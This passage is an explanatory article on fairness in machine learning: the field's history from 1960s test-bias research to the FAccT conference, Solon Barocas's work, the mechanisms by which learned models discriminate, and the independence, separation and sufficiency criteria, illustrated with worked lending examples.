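# Fairness in machine learning and the work of Solon Barocas

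## What does the field study, and how did it form?

Fairness in machine learning is the study of computer systems that learn from data and help decide things about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or release on bail. Such a system can treat one group worse than another even when nobody intended it. Researchers ask how that happens, how to define and measure it, and what a developer, a company or a court can do about it. Most of the published work comes from computer scientists, with a sizeable minority from law, philosophy and the social sciences. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2020) describes the field as a niche with a few papers a year before it grew into a major subfield, mostly within about two years.

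### A lender and its model

A lender may want to predict which applicants will repay. Its records of past borrowers contain inputs such as income, debts and years in the same job, along with the outcome, which is whether the borrower repaid. A record with its outcome is called a labelled example. A learning algorithm searches for a formula that predicts the outcome from the inputs with as little error as possible on these examples. The lender then applies this formula, called a model, to new applicants.

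The target variable is the outcome that the model learns to predict, and somebody has to choose it. A lender could reasonably choose "repaid in full", "never more than ninety days late" or "made the lender money", and each choice would produce a different model.

The model outputs a score, here an estimated chance of repayment between 0 and 1. The lender sets a threshold, say 0.75, and approves everyone who scores at or above it. That threshold would suit a lender that loses three times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, because at a score of 0.75 the profit from three repaid loans just covers the loss from one default. In the field's papers, *R* usually stands for the score, *D* for the decision, *Y* for the true outcome and *A* for the group a person belongs to.

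Suppose the lender tests the model on 1,000 past borrowers whose records were not in the training data. Comparing decisions with outcomes gives the four cells of a confusion table (or confusion matrix). "Positive" means only that the person repaid, or that the model predicts repayment.

| | Repaid | Defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at or above 0.75 (approve) | 640 true positives | 60 false positives | 700 |
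| Score below 0.75 (refuse) | 160 false negatives | 140 true negatives | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Most of the field's measures are ratios of these cells:

- The base rate is the share of people for whom the outcome occurs: 800 of 1,000, or 80%.
- The true positive rate is the share of actual repayers whom the model marks positive: 640 of 800, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of actual defaulters whom it marks positive: 60 of 200, or 30%.
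- The positive predictive value is the share of approved people who do repay: 640 of 700, or about 91%.

The true positive rate is the share the model approved among people who repaid. The positive predictive value is the share who repaid among people the lender approved. Much of the later argument arises because some people judge a model by the first kind of measure and others by the second.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The model classifies 780 people correctly, while approving everybody would be correct for 800. But if a good loan earns one unit and a default costs three, approving everybody earns 800 − 600 = 200 units, and using the model earns 640 − 180 = 460. Lowering the threshold would approve more of the 160 good borrowers the model rejects, but also more defaulters, so the true and false positive rates tend to rise together.

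Questions of fairness arise when the lender computes these numbers separately for men and women, or for black and white applicants. Sex and race are protected attributes, which are characteristics, like age and disability, on which law or morality restricts unequal treatment. The base rate and every other number on the list may differ between two groups. The field has argued longest about which of these differences count as unfair, a debate that began before machine learning.

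### The first round: test fairness, 1966–1976

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers and by universities that received federal funds, and the tests both used to select people immediately came under suspicion. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) recovered the research that followed in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. In an early case they describe, an Illinois state examiner found in 1964 that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a black applicant, by using a five-minute screening test that took no account of cultural disadvantage. The state's Supreme Court later found that Myart had passed the test, so it never ruled on whether the test was fair.

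A test has the same parts as the lender's model. The questions correspond to the inputs, the total mark to the score, the pass mark to the threshold, and later grades or job performance to the target variable. The mathematics therefore carries over almost unchanged. T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the company that ran many of these tests, gave the first formal definition of bias. Under her definition, a test is biased against a group if a single line used to predict everybody's college grades from their test scores consistently predicts grades that are too low for that group's members. She checked the SAT, the American college entrance test, at three state-supported colleges and found little sign of such bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT tended to overpredict black students' grades.

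Others objected that Cleary's definition ignored the unequal error rates that appear when groups have different base rates. Over the next decade they proposed rival definitions, several of which machine-learning researchers defined again some forty years later. The table gives the main ones in the lender's terms, with the modern counterparts that Hutchinson and Mitchell assign to them. Three of those names recur throughout the field. Independence means that scores are unrelated to group. Separation means that scores are unrelated to group among people with the same true outcome, so error rates are equal across groups. Sufficiency means that a given score corresponds to the same chance of repayment in every group.

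| Proposal | Requirement | Modern counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary, 1966–68 | One prediction line fits every group | Sufficiency, if scores and outcomes follow a bell curve |
| Thorndike, 1971 | Number approved divided by number who would repay is equal across groups | None |
| Cole, 1973 | Equal true positive rates | Part of separation |
| Linn, 1973 | Equal positive predictive values | Part of sufficiency |
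| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | Equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates | Separation |

Not everyone who wrote down a criterion was in favour of it. Linn, and Petersen and Novick, were mapping the possibilities.

Richard Darlington showed in 1971 that the proposals conflict. He expressed each of four criteria as the correlation it requires between test score and group membership. If group and outcome correlate at 0.2, the value Darlington used, and score and outcome at 0.5, Cleary's criterion requires a correlation of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 and Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third criterion, close to what is now called separation, requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and a fourth, close to independence, requires zero. The first three agree only if the score predicts the outcome perfectly or if group and outcome are unrelated. Cleary's criterion also has the awkward consequence that the worse a test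 predicts the outcome, the more closely its scores may track group membership and still pass as fair.

The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to the subject in the spring of 1976, after which work on formal criteria largely stopped. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this to the lack of an agreed way to choose between the definitions. Robert Linn had written that "values are implicit in the models" and needed explicit treatment, which statistics could not provide. In 2001, Nancy Cole called the results disappointing. Meanwhile, practice developed separately from the research. In 1981 the US Employment Service began ranking each test-taker only against members of the same ethnic group. It adopted the policy without public debate, and Congress banned it in 1991. Test designers do still use one technique from that period. They compare how people of equal measured ability,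 but from different groups, do on each question, and they review or drop questions that show a gap. The technique may have survived because designers can use it without first settling what a fair selection would be.

### From biased computers to discriminatory rules

Concern about computers themselves arose separately. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum defined a biased system as one that systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. By this definition, a consistent error that does nobody an injustice is not bias, and neither is a one-off injustice. They sorted bias into three types by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the designers, as when a lender's old records reflect the prejudices of loan officers. Technical bias comes from the limits and workings of the technology. Emergent bias appears only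 in use, for instance when a lender applies a system built for salaried applicants to people with irregular incomes.

Research on using algorithms to find discrimination in data began at the University of Pisa. In *Discrimination aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied the rules that software extracts from past decisions, and showed that these rules can still discriminate after the protected attribute is deleted. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini), the longer version of the paper, gives the example of an imagined credit dataset in which 25% of all New Yorkers, but 75% of black New Yorkers, are classed as "bad credit". The second rate is three times the first, so an analyst whose limit is a threefold increase would flag the rule that links black New Yorkers to bad credit.

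With race removed from the data, a rule still puts people in one neighbourhood, 10451, into the bad class 95% of the time. Census figures show that 80% of the people there are black. Even if the 5% of residents not in the bad class were all black, they would make up only 5/80, or about 6%, of the black residents. So at least about 94% of black residents are in the bad class, some 3.7 times the city's overall rate. The analyst has found redlining, the refusal of credit by district, in a dataset that doesn't include race. The neighbourhood is a proxy, an input that stands in for a protected attribute because the two are correlated.

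The Pisa group saw their method chiefly as a tool for auditors and regulators, who could run it on decisions made by human officials as well as by models. They also saw early that the subject needed lawyers. *Big data mining, fairness and privacy* (Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues, 2011) set out a joint research programme by computer scientists and legal scholars, mostly from European universities.

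### A workshop, a conference and a textbook

The field got a meeting place on 12 December 2014, when Solon Barocas and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt ran a one-day workshop in Montreal at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They called it *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, and it became known as FAT/ML. The workshop responded to a White House review from earlier that year, which had warned that decisions based on big data could discriminate without anyone intending it and had called for more technical expertise to prevent this. Hardt and Barocas asked the machine-learning community which formal fairness properties are meaningful and how a classifier can stay accurate without discriminatory bias.

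The data scientist Cathy O'Neil, a speaker on the closing panel, described the day in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), on her blog mathbabe. She wrote that when she began to study these questions in 2011, nobody else was thinking about them, as far as she knew. The Pisa group had by then been publishing for three years, and the testing literature was forty years old. According to the new field's own textbook, the field kept rediscovering what was already known.

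The workshop ran every year and became a conference in February 2018, held at New York University's law school with Barocas as general chair. The organisers' press release (ACM FAccT) announced more than 450 attendees, 17 peer-reviewed papers and keynotes from a computer scientist and a law professor. The conference was first called FAT*. According to the blog post "Critical reflections on FAT* 2018", the asterisk was a wildcard, signalling a wider range than FAT/ML and its sister workshops had covered. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists, took on the conference in 2019, and it became FAccT in January 2020, according to its by-laws (FAccT, 2023). It has since grown, and the programme chairs reported 985 submissions for the 2026 meeting in Montreal, up from 812 the year before, of which they accepted 325 (FAccT, 2026).

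The textbook *Fairness and machine learning* grew out of courses that Barocas at Cornell, Hardt at Berkeley and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton each taught in the autumn of 2017. They merged their notes, and MIT Press published the book in 2023. The full text is free online. Its nine chapters run from the legitimacy of automated decisions through formal criteria, causality and US law to the datasets that researchers rely on. On the introductory page, *About the book*, the three promise neither an all-encompassing definition of fairness nor a quick technical fix. They deliberately keep the scope narrow, leaving out job losses from automation and AI safety and treating remedies mainly as ways of making fairer decisions. They also warn readers not to take comfort in that narrowness. For example, they say that making face recognition equally accurate for all races does not settle whether anyone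 should use it in public spaces.

### What the researchers do

Researchers in the field define fairness, prove results about those definitions, and build methods for achieving it. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that a fair system treats people similarly when they are similar with respect to the task. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proved that false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values cannot all be equal across groups except in trivial cases. This result bore directly on a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Chouldechova and Roth credit Richard Zemel and colleagues with the first fair representations, which re-encode data to keep what is useful for a task and remove what reveals the protected attribute.

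An audit tests a system from outside. At the 2014 workshop, Michael Tschantz reported an experiment that he and Anupam Datta had run on Google's advertising, using simulated users who differed only in their stated sex. The simulated men got far more advertisements for coaching for jobs paying over $200,000. However, according to O'Neil's report, the advertisers may have chosen to target men, and the same experiment an hour later might have come out differently. Audits have stayed prominent. For example, PMLR's *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* include Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's test of commercial face-analysis software.

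Legal scholars study how existing law applies to these problems. The best-known example is *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by Barocas and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst. Other researchers do fieldwork on systems in use. Chouldechova and colleagues won a prize at the 2018 conference for a case study of the risk model behind a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Other work is critical, and some of it criticises the field itself. Young, Katell and Krafft accused FAccT of being open to corporate capture and of neglecting the people whom algorithms harm most. Google and Facebook's research arm had been among the funders of the 2018 meeting. Under by-laws from 2023, the organisers should aim to get no more than a fifth of the sponsorship money from any one sponsor, and a second employee of a for-profit company cannot join the executive committee.

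These kinds of work have not received equal attention. For *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) read all 224 papers and abstracts from the conference's first four years and sorted them by topic and method. Fairness was a topic in 69% of them, and accountability and transparency in 26% each. About 61% were technical or scientific and about 10% were law. Most of the fairness papers dealt with unequal outcomes between groups, few dealt with fair procedure, and the accountability papers offered little on regulation. Only 23 papers used original empirical data. The most used ready-made datasets, all public, were an income survey, the COMPAS records and the German credit data that the Pisa group had used in 2008. These counts come from a full reading and are more reliable than the survey in the same study, which only 60 of the 918 people approached answered. The share of papers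 on law, ethics and social science had grown by 2021.

### Solon Barocas

Barocas came to the subject from media studies. He earned his doctorate in New York University's Department of Media, Culture, and Communication, according to World Science Festival's *Solon Barocas*, and held research posts at Princeton and Microsoft before becoming an assistant professor of information science at Cornell. Microsoft Research's profile *Solon Barocas* lists him as a Senior Principal Researcher in its New York City laboratory, where he is in a group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. He is also an adjunct at Cornell and a faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. He helped found the 2014 workshop and the conference that grew out of it.

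His research started with how a learned model comes to discriminate, the subject of his 2016 article with Selbst. It then moved to law, including a 2022 article, listed in the Berkman Klein Center's *Solon Barocas*, on how the US consumer-protection regulator could reach cases that discrimination law misses. Several recent papers deal with less discriminatory algorithms, which are models that serve the same business purpose with a smaller gap between groups. ML Anthology's *Barocas, Solon* lists two of them, from 2024 and 2026, on how far a firm can search for such a model and when it may stop. A 2026 study looks at how lenders run their fairness programmes in practice. In other work, he considers whether an accurate prediction helps anyone to act on it, and whether institutions should decide some matters by prediction at all. Since 2023 he has also worked on the demeaning or stereotyped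 output of image-tagging systems and on how to measure what generative AI does. He and his co-authors treat that measurement as a problem for social science.

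## How does a learned model come to discriminate?

A lender or employer makes many choices before a learning algorithm runs, and most of them can unintentionally disadvantage one group. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) described five ways for discrimination to enter through these choices: the outcome the model predicts, the examples it learns from, the inputs it receives, proxies for group membership, and deliberate masking of intent. Only masking requires an intent to discriminate. The second half of the article covers what US employment law can do about such discrimination.

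### The target variable

An employer who wants a model to find "good" employees has to define good, just as the lender had to define a good loan. An employer that wants personable salespeople may settle for sales figures, because nobody has measured how personable its staff are. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law that some definitions can disadvantage protected groups more than others. This can happen because the chosen quality is more common in one group, because the records measure it less accurately for one group, or because the available inputs predict it less well for one group.

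The best-documented case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, commercial algorithms score patients to find those who need help most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, target and scores of one of the most widely used tools, along with the medical records of the patients it scored. Outside researchers rarely get such access. The sample covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

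The tool used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

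The score was about right as a prediction of cost for both groups, though. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The bias arose because black patients got less treatment than white patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the likely causes include difficulty getting transport or time off work, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat black patients. By predicting cost accurately, the score therefore underestimated how ill black patients were relative to white patients. An auditor who checked only that a given score meant the same cost in both groups, which is a form of sufficiency, would have passed the tool.

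To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer cut-off. They swapped healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile for sicker black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That simulation depends on which illnesses patients turned out to have, and this information isn't available in advance. For a more practical test, the researchers trained three new models on the same inputs, again without race, and changed only the target. The table shows the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

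| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of the three targets, and the models differ only moderately in how much cost or illness they capture. Yet the black share of the top group nearly doubles between the first row and the last. Doctors had the final say on most enrolments but corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

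Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated it on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and found the same pattern, with black patients having 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with equal scores. The two sides then kept the learning method but tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the study came out, they had begun an unpaid collaboration to build such changes into a later version.

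### How a company arrives at its target

Predicting cost was an easy choice, since insurers already record it and the rest of the industry predicted it too. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) examine how companies come to make such choices, as people turn a vague aim into something a model can predict. They think critics overlook this work when they blame either the goal or the technology. For example, some American colleges predict how large a discount would win over each applicant. A college can gain $240,000 over four years by splitting one poor student's $20,000 scholarship into four discounts for richer students, who pay the remaining fees. One critic says the college asked an unethical question from the start, and another says data mining encourages such questions.

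To observe that work, one of the two spent six months of 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company and conducted more than fifty interviews there. They report on a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its managers wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

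Staff disagreed about what quality meant, but accepted that a good lead was one that brought the dealer business, which came to mean one the dealer could finance. Since dealers had different approval rules, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to say yes. But the data scientists found that few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, which left too little data to learn from. They turned to credit scores, which matter a great deal in these approvals. The law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores without people's consent, and the company had rough ranges for only about a tenth of its leads, so the data scientists planned to predict the rest. The ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped. Someone then pointed to market research and some trade wisdom suggesting that a score above 500 greatly improved the odds of approval, and the task became predicting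 whose score was above 500.

It didn't work. Many people fell between 476 and 525, on either side of the line, and the models sorted them barely better than chance. Free tax data by zip code didn't help. The team couldn't tell whether commercial data would help without buying it, so they didn't buy it. The company halted the project two months later.

The two versions of the task would have treated people differently. Matching gives nearly everyone a chance with some dealer, but it also reproduces whatever prejudices the dealers' past decisions contain. The cut-off at 500 excludes everyone below it, including people whom some dealers would have financed, but it might send dealers customers they had not considered. Passi and Barocas don't think either is clearly fairer, but they find it striking that nobody at the company discussed the question. The company chose based on the available data,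 the price of more data and the convenience of a two-way classification.

This account covers one abandoned project at one firm and gives no figures on how either version would have affected different races, though the authors saw similar dynamics in the company's other projects. It also explains why testing the finished model can come too late, because by then the important choice looks like a fact about the problem. Black, Naidu and colleagues complain in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* that work on bias often amounts to enforcing an arbitrarily chosen fairness measure, and they want researchers to examine the design choices throughout the process.

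### Tainted examples

A model can learn to discriminate even from a sensible target if the people who recorded the target were prejudiced. St George's Hospital in London used its earlier admissions decisions to build a program that sorted applicants to its medical school. Barocas and Selbst recount that those decisions had disfavoured women and racial minorities whose credentials were equal to other applicants', and that the program continued the practice. If an employer has long undervalued its disabled staff, a model trained on its performance reviews would learn to undervalue them too.

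Ordinary testing does not catch this error, because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data. Suppose that 60 of every 100 workers in each of two groups do a job well, but managers recognise only 45 of the 60 in one group. A model that copied the managers would score 100% on a test made from their reviews, while a model that correctly identified all 60 would appear to get 15 people in that group wrong. A developer who compared the models by accuracy would choose the prejudiced one.

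Some targets are more exposed to this than others. The textbook's chapter *Introduction* points out that a court knows exactly which defendants turned up for trial, but nobody knows exactly who committed a crime. Developers of risk tools therefore use arrests, which also reflect whom the police watch and stop. Sales figures may reflect customers' prejudices, even though they seem safer than a manager's opinion. Correcting the labels afterwards is also hard because, as Barocas notes in his slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, it requires knowing what an unprejudiced assessor would have decided, or how somebody would have performed under conditions that never existed.

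### Samples that leave people out

Training examples can each be accurate and still misrepresent the population. Boston collected data on potholes through a smartphone app, Street Bump, so its records overrepresented richer districts, where more people had smartphones. Similarly, a firm that rarely employed older people has few records of them doing well.

A learning algorithm usually minimises average error over all examples, so its errors on a small group have little effect on the rule it learns. If a group makes up 5% of the data, a rule that is wrong about 30% of its members adds only 1.5 percentage points to the overall error. The algorithm will still select that rule if better predictions for everyone else lower the overall error by two points. This does harm when the signs of success differ between groups, for instance when good older workers have different credentials from good younger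 ones. If the signs were the same for everyone, having few examples from one group would matter much less.

The standard case is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its system as Face++. Two existing collections of faces used in such research were 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced one, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. They used portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each face by skin type.

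IBM's system misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, 12.0% of darker-skinned men, 7.1% of lighter-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru reported that no company's error rate for lighter-skinned men exceeded 0.8%. Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin alone would have hidden much of this disparity, since the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women.

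All three companies released new versions within seven months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. IBM's rate had fallen to about 17%. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that were not in the original audit. Amazon's system misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and that of Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5%. Being named publicly seems to have prompted the improvements, although the comparison covers only five companies, which were not randomly assigned to the audit.

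Skewed training data is the most likely explanation for the errors, but none of this proves it, because Buolamwini and Gebru tested the systems from outside. A rival explanation, that dark skin is harder to photograph, fits poorly with such quick progress. Buolamwini made that point herself, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*.

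### Too little detail

A model may have a fair target and plenty of good, correctly labeled examples, and still lack the inputs it needs to judge some people well. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's college, which is a weak indicator of the person's skills. Suppose that half of the qualified applicants in one group went to a well-regarded college, but only a tenth in another. Even an unprejudiced employer who interviews only graduates of such colleges wrongly rejects 50% of the qualified applicants in the first group and 90% in the second.

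Better information would help. Barocas and Selbst report that recruiters who used new sources of data had found skilled people whom others overlooked, and had made their clients' workforces more diverse. But checking a college's name is free, while testing skill costs money, so an employer can act rationally and still assess one group less accurately. Measuring accuracy can't settle whether the savings justify that, because it is a moral question.

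More detailed data does not always favour the disadvantaged. Barocas observes that a company with coarse data may offer everybody the same price and level of service, which spreads risk across customers. Finer data may help the company find good customers in a district it used to refuse, but it may also reveal individual customers the company would prefer to drop.

### Proxies, and why deleting the protected attribute does not help

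Sometimes an input helps to predict the target and also tracks group membership. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of its best predictors. Because American cities are racially segregated, distance could also reveal race, so Evolv dropped it. Other companies kept it. Such cases are difficult because the model is not making a mistake. It can be accurate because the groups' circumstances are unequal, as with the neighbourhood in the Pisa group's credit example. Barocas and Selbst found no obvious way to decide how closely an input may track a group before it becomes worrying, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it.

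The textbook's chapter *Classification* explains why deleting race or sex from the data, an approach known as fairness through unawareness, fails to prevent discrimination when there are many inputs. In the United States, for example, visiting the website Pinterest was slightly more common among women. That alone is far too weak a clue to identify anyone's sex, but the many such clues in a browsing history can together identify it quite well.

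Small differences between groups add up quickly across many inputs. Suppose two groups are of equal size, and each person has *n* independent inputs, each following a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. One group averages a fifth of a standard deviation higher than the other on every input. When each person's inputs are added up, the gap between the groups' average totals grows in proportion to *n*, but the spread of the totals grows only with √*n*, so the gap is 0.2√*n* standard deviations. An analyst who places the dividing line halfway between the two averages guesses a person's group correctly with probability Φ(0.1√*n*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean.

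| Number of inputs | Correct guesses of group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 400 | 98% |

Real inputs overlap in what they reveal, so accuracy rises more slowly as inputs are added, but a model can still infer the protected attribute by combining them. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding, because the other inputs already contain that information.

A lender that deletes the group attribute *A* and retrains its model on the remaining inputs *X* can end up with the same scores. The best possible score for an outcome *Y* is P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *A*), the chance of a positive outcome given all the inputs and the group. If *X* is enough to work out *A*, then knowing *A* adds nothing, and that score equals P(*Y* = 1 | *X*). The retrained model will then give every applicant the same score as before, provided the algorithm is flexible enough and has enough data to find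 it. If *X* reveals *A* only approximately, the new scores will usually be close to the old ones. This can happen without anyone instructing the algorithm to reconstruct race or sex, because it combines the inputs in whatever way reduces error, and that often involves inferring group membership.

When a model has only a few carefully chosen inputs, there may be no substitute for the deleted attribute, so deleting it does change the model, and can make it worse. Suitable medication sometimes differs by race because race correlates with an underlying cause, and a model that ignores the difference could harm the patient. Deletion also leaves other causes of discrimination in place. The health tool never received race as an input, and its bias came entirely from using cost as the target.

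### Masking

All of this can happen by accident, but a person who wants to discriminate can also do it on purpose. An employer who wanted fewer black staff could use commuting distance as an input and justify it with statistics on turnover. He could require a degree the job doesn't need, knowing that fewer people in one group have it, or train the model on reviews by a manager whose prejudices he shares. In each case he could truthfully say that the software was not given anyone's race.

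In 2015, most people who wrote about big data and discrimination worried about masking, the use of a model to hide deliberate discrimination. Barocas and Selbst accepted that it was technically possible but thought it the lesser danger. They argued that employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little from an elaborate disguise, while accidental discrimination is likely to be more common and easier to miss. They based this argument on incentives rather than a count of cases, and successful masking would be hard to count. An outsider who finds commuting distance in a hiring model can't tell from the model whether the employer was thinking about turnover or race, but can measure how differently the model treats racial groups.

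## How is fairness between groups defined?

An auditor who wants to measure how a model treats two groups must first decide which numbers should be equal. Researchers have proposed dozens of answers, which the textbook's chapter *Classification* reduces to essentially three: independence, separation and sufficiency. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) lists demographic parity, equalised odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity as the most widely used group definitions, and all four still fit this scheme.

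Each criterion is a statement about the score *R*, the group *A* and the true outcome *Y*. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", so *R* ⊥ *A* means that knowing people's group gives no information about their scores. For a yes/no decision, the criteria require rates from the confusion table to be equal across groups. They also use one further rate, the negative predictive value, which is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.

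| Criterion | For a score | For a yes/no decision | Other names | Weaker versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | *R* ⊥ *A* | Equal selection rates | Demographic parity, statistical parity, group fairness | Equal selection rates among people with the same qualifications (conditional demographic parity) |
| Separation | *R* ⊥ *A* given *Y* | Equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates | Equalised odds, error rate balance, error rate parity | Equal true positive rates only (equal opportunity); equal false positive rates only (predictive equality) |
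| Sufficiency | *Y* ⊥ *A* given *R* | Equal positive and equal negative predictive values | Conditional use accuracy; calibration within groups is nearly the same | Equal positive predictive values only (predictive parity) |

### A worked example

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, of whom 500 in group A and 200 in group B would repay a loan. In both groups, the lender's model approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

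| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 400 | 160 |
| Defaulters approved | 100 | 160 |
| Repayers refused | 100 | 40 |
| Defaulters refused | 400 | 640 |
| Selection rate | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 320 of 1,000 = 32% |
| True positive rate | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 160 of 800 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 320 = 50% |
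| Negative predictive value | 400 of 500 = 80% | 640 of 680 = 94% |

Only separation holds. A repayer has the same chance of a loan in either group, and so does a defaulter, but group B gets fewer loans and half of its borrowers default. The predictive values differ because the groups have different base rates. If *p* is a group's base rate, its positive predictive value is

PPV = (TPR × *p*) / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)),

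where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For group B this gives 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), or 50%. With base rates this far apart, no useful but imperfect score could meet any two of the three criteria.

Exact equality is rare in real data, so auditors allow some tolerance. They may accept a gap of at most ε between the two rates, or require the lower rate to be at least 0.8 of the higher, a figure from the four-fifths rule in American employment law. The lender's selection rates differ by 18 percentage points and their ratio is 0.64, so it would fail most versions of either test. But the two tests can give different results. Selection rates of 4% and 1% are only three points apart but fail the ratio test at 0.25, while rates of 90% and 75% are fifteen points apart but pass it at 0.83.

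If a score satisfies independence or separation, then so does any decision a lender makes by applying the same threshold to everyone. But an auditor who finds that the decisions satisfy a criterion at a few thresholds can't conclude that the score does. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) point out in *The Pokémon Theorem* that two groups can have equal rates at every threshold the auditor checks and unequal rates at another. They also prove a more general result: if the groups' inputs differ in any way, then no finite list of passed tests rules out a further comparison that the groups would fail. This is a very strict standard, since it counts differences that few people would call unfair, but it is still a good reason not to treat a passed checklist as proof of fairness.

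### Independence

Some people favour independence because they think all groups have an equal claim to a good, so each should get its proportional share. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), a catalogue of definitions that Barocas co-wrote, gives other reasons for leaving the outcome out of the comparison. Nearly every defendant would rather go home than wait for trial in jail, whatever he would do once released. The outcome may be unrecorded, or recorded wrongly more often for one group. A real gap in outcomes may also be the product of injustice. Independence is also the easiest criterion to handle mathematically, which partly explains its popularity among researchers.

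The standard objection to requiring equal selection rates is that a firm can meet the requirement by choosing carelessly in one group. Suppose the lender keeps its model for group A but fills 500 places for group B by lottery. Both selection rates are now 50%. In group A, 400 of the 500 borrowers repay, but in group B only about 100 do. The lender's records will make group B look like worse borrowers than if the lender had chosen carefully. This can happen without malice, because a company with few past records from one group may be worse at judging its members. *Classification* compares the result to the "glass cliff", the finding that firms are more likely to appoint women and people of colour as chief executives when the firm is already struggling, and tend to replace them with white men when it then does badly.

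Independence also rules out a perfect model whenever base rates differ. A lender that could foresee every outcome would approve 500 people in group A and 200 in group B, which violates independence. Hardt, Price and Srebro argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) that such a predictor can hardly count as discriminatory. Their argument is convincing if the outcome fairly measures what people deserve, but someone who supports independence because the outcome itself reflects injustice has no reason to accept it.

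A compromise is to require equal selection rates only among people who share some legitimate qualification, such as the same level of education. But it is hard to decide which qualifications are legitimate. An employer who used a needless degree requirement to mask discrimination would pass a test that compared only people with equal education.

### Separation

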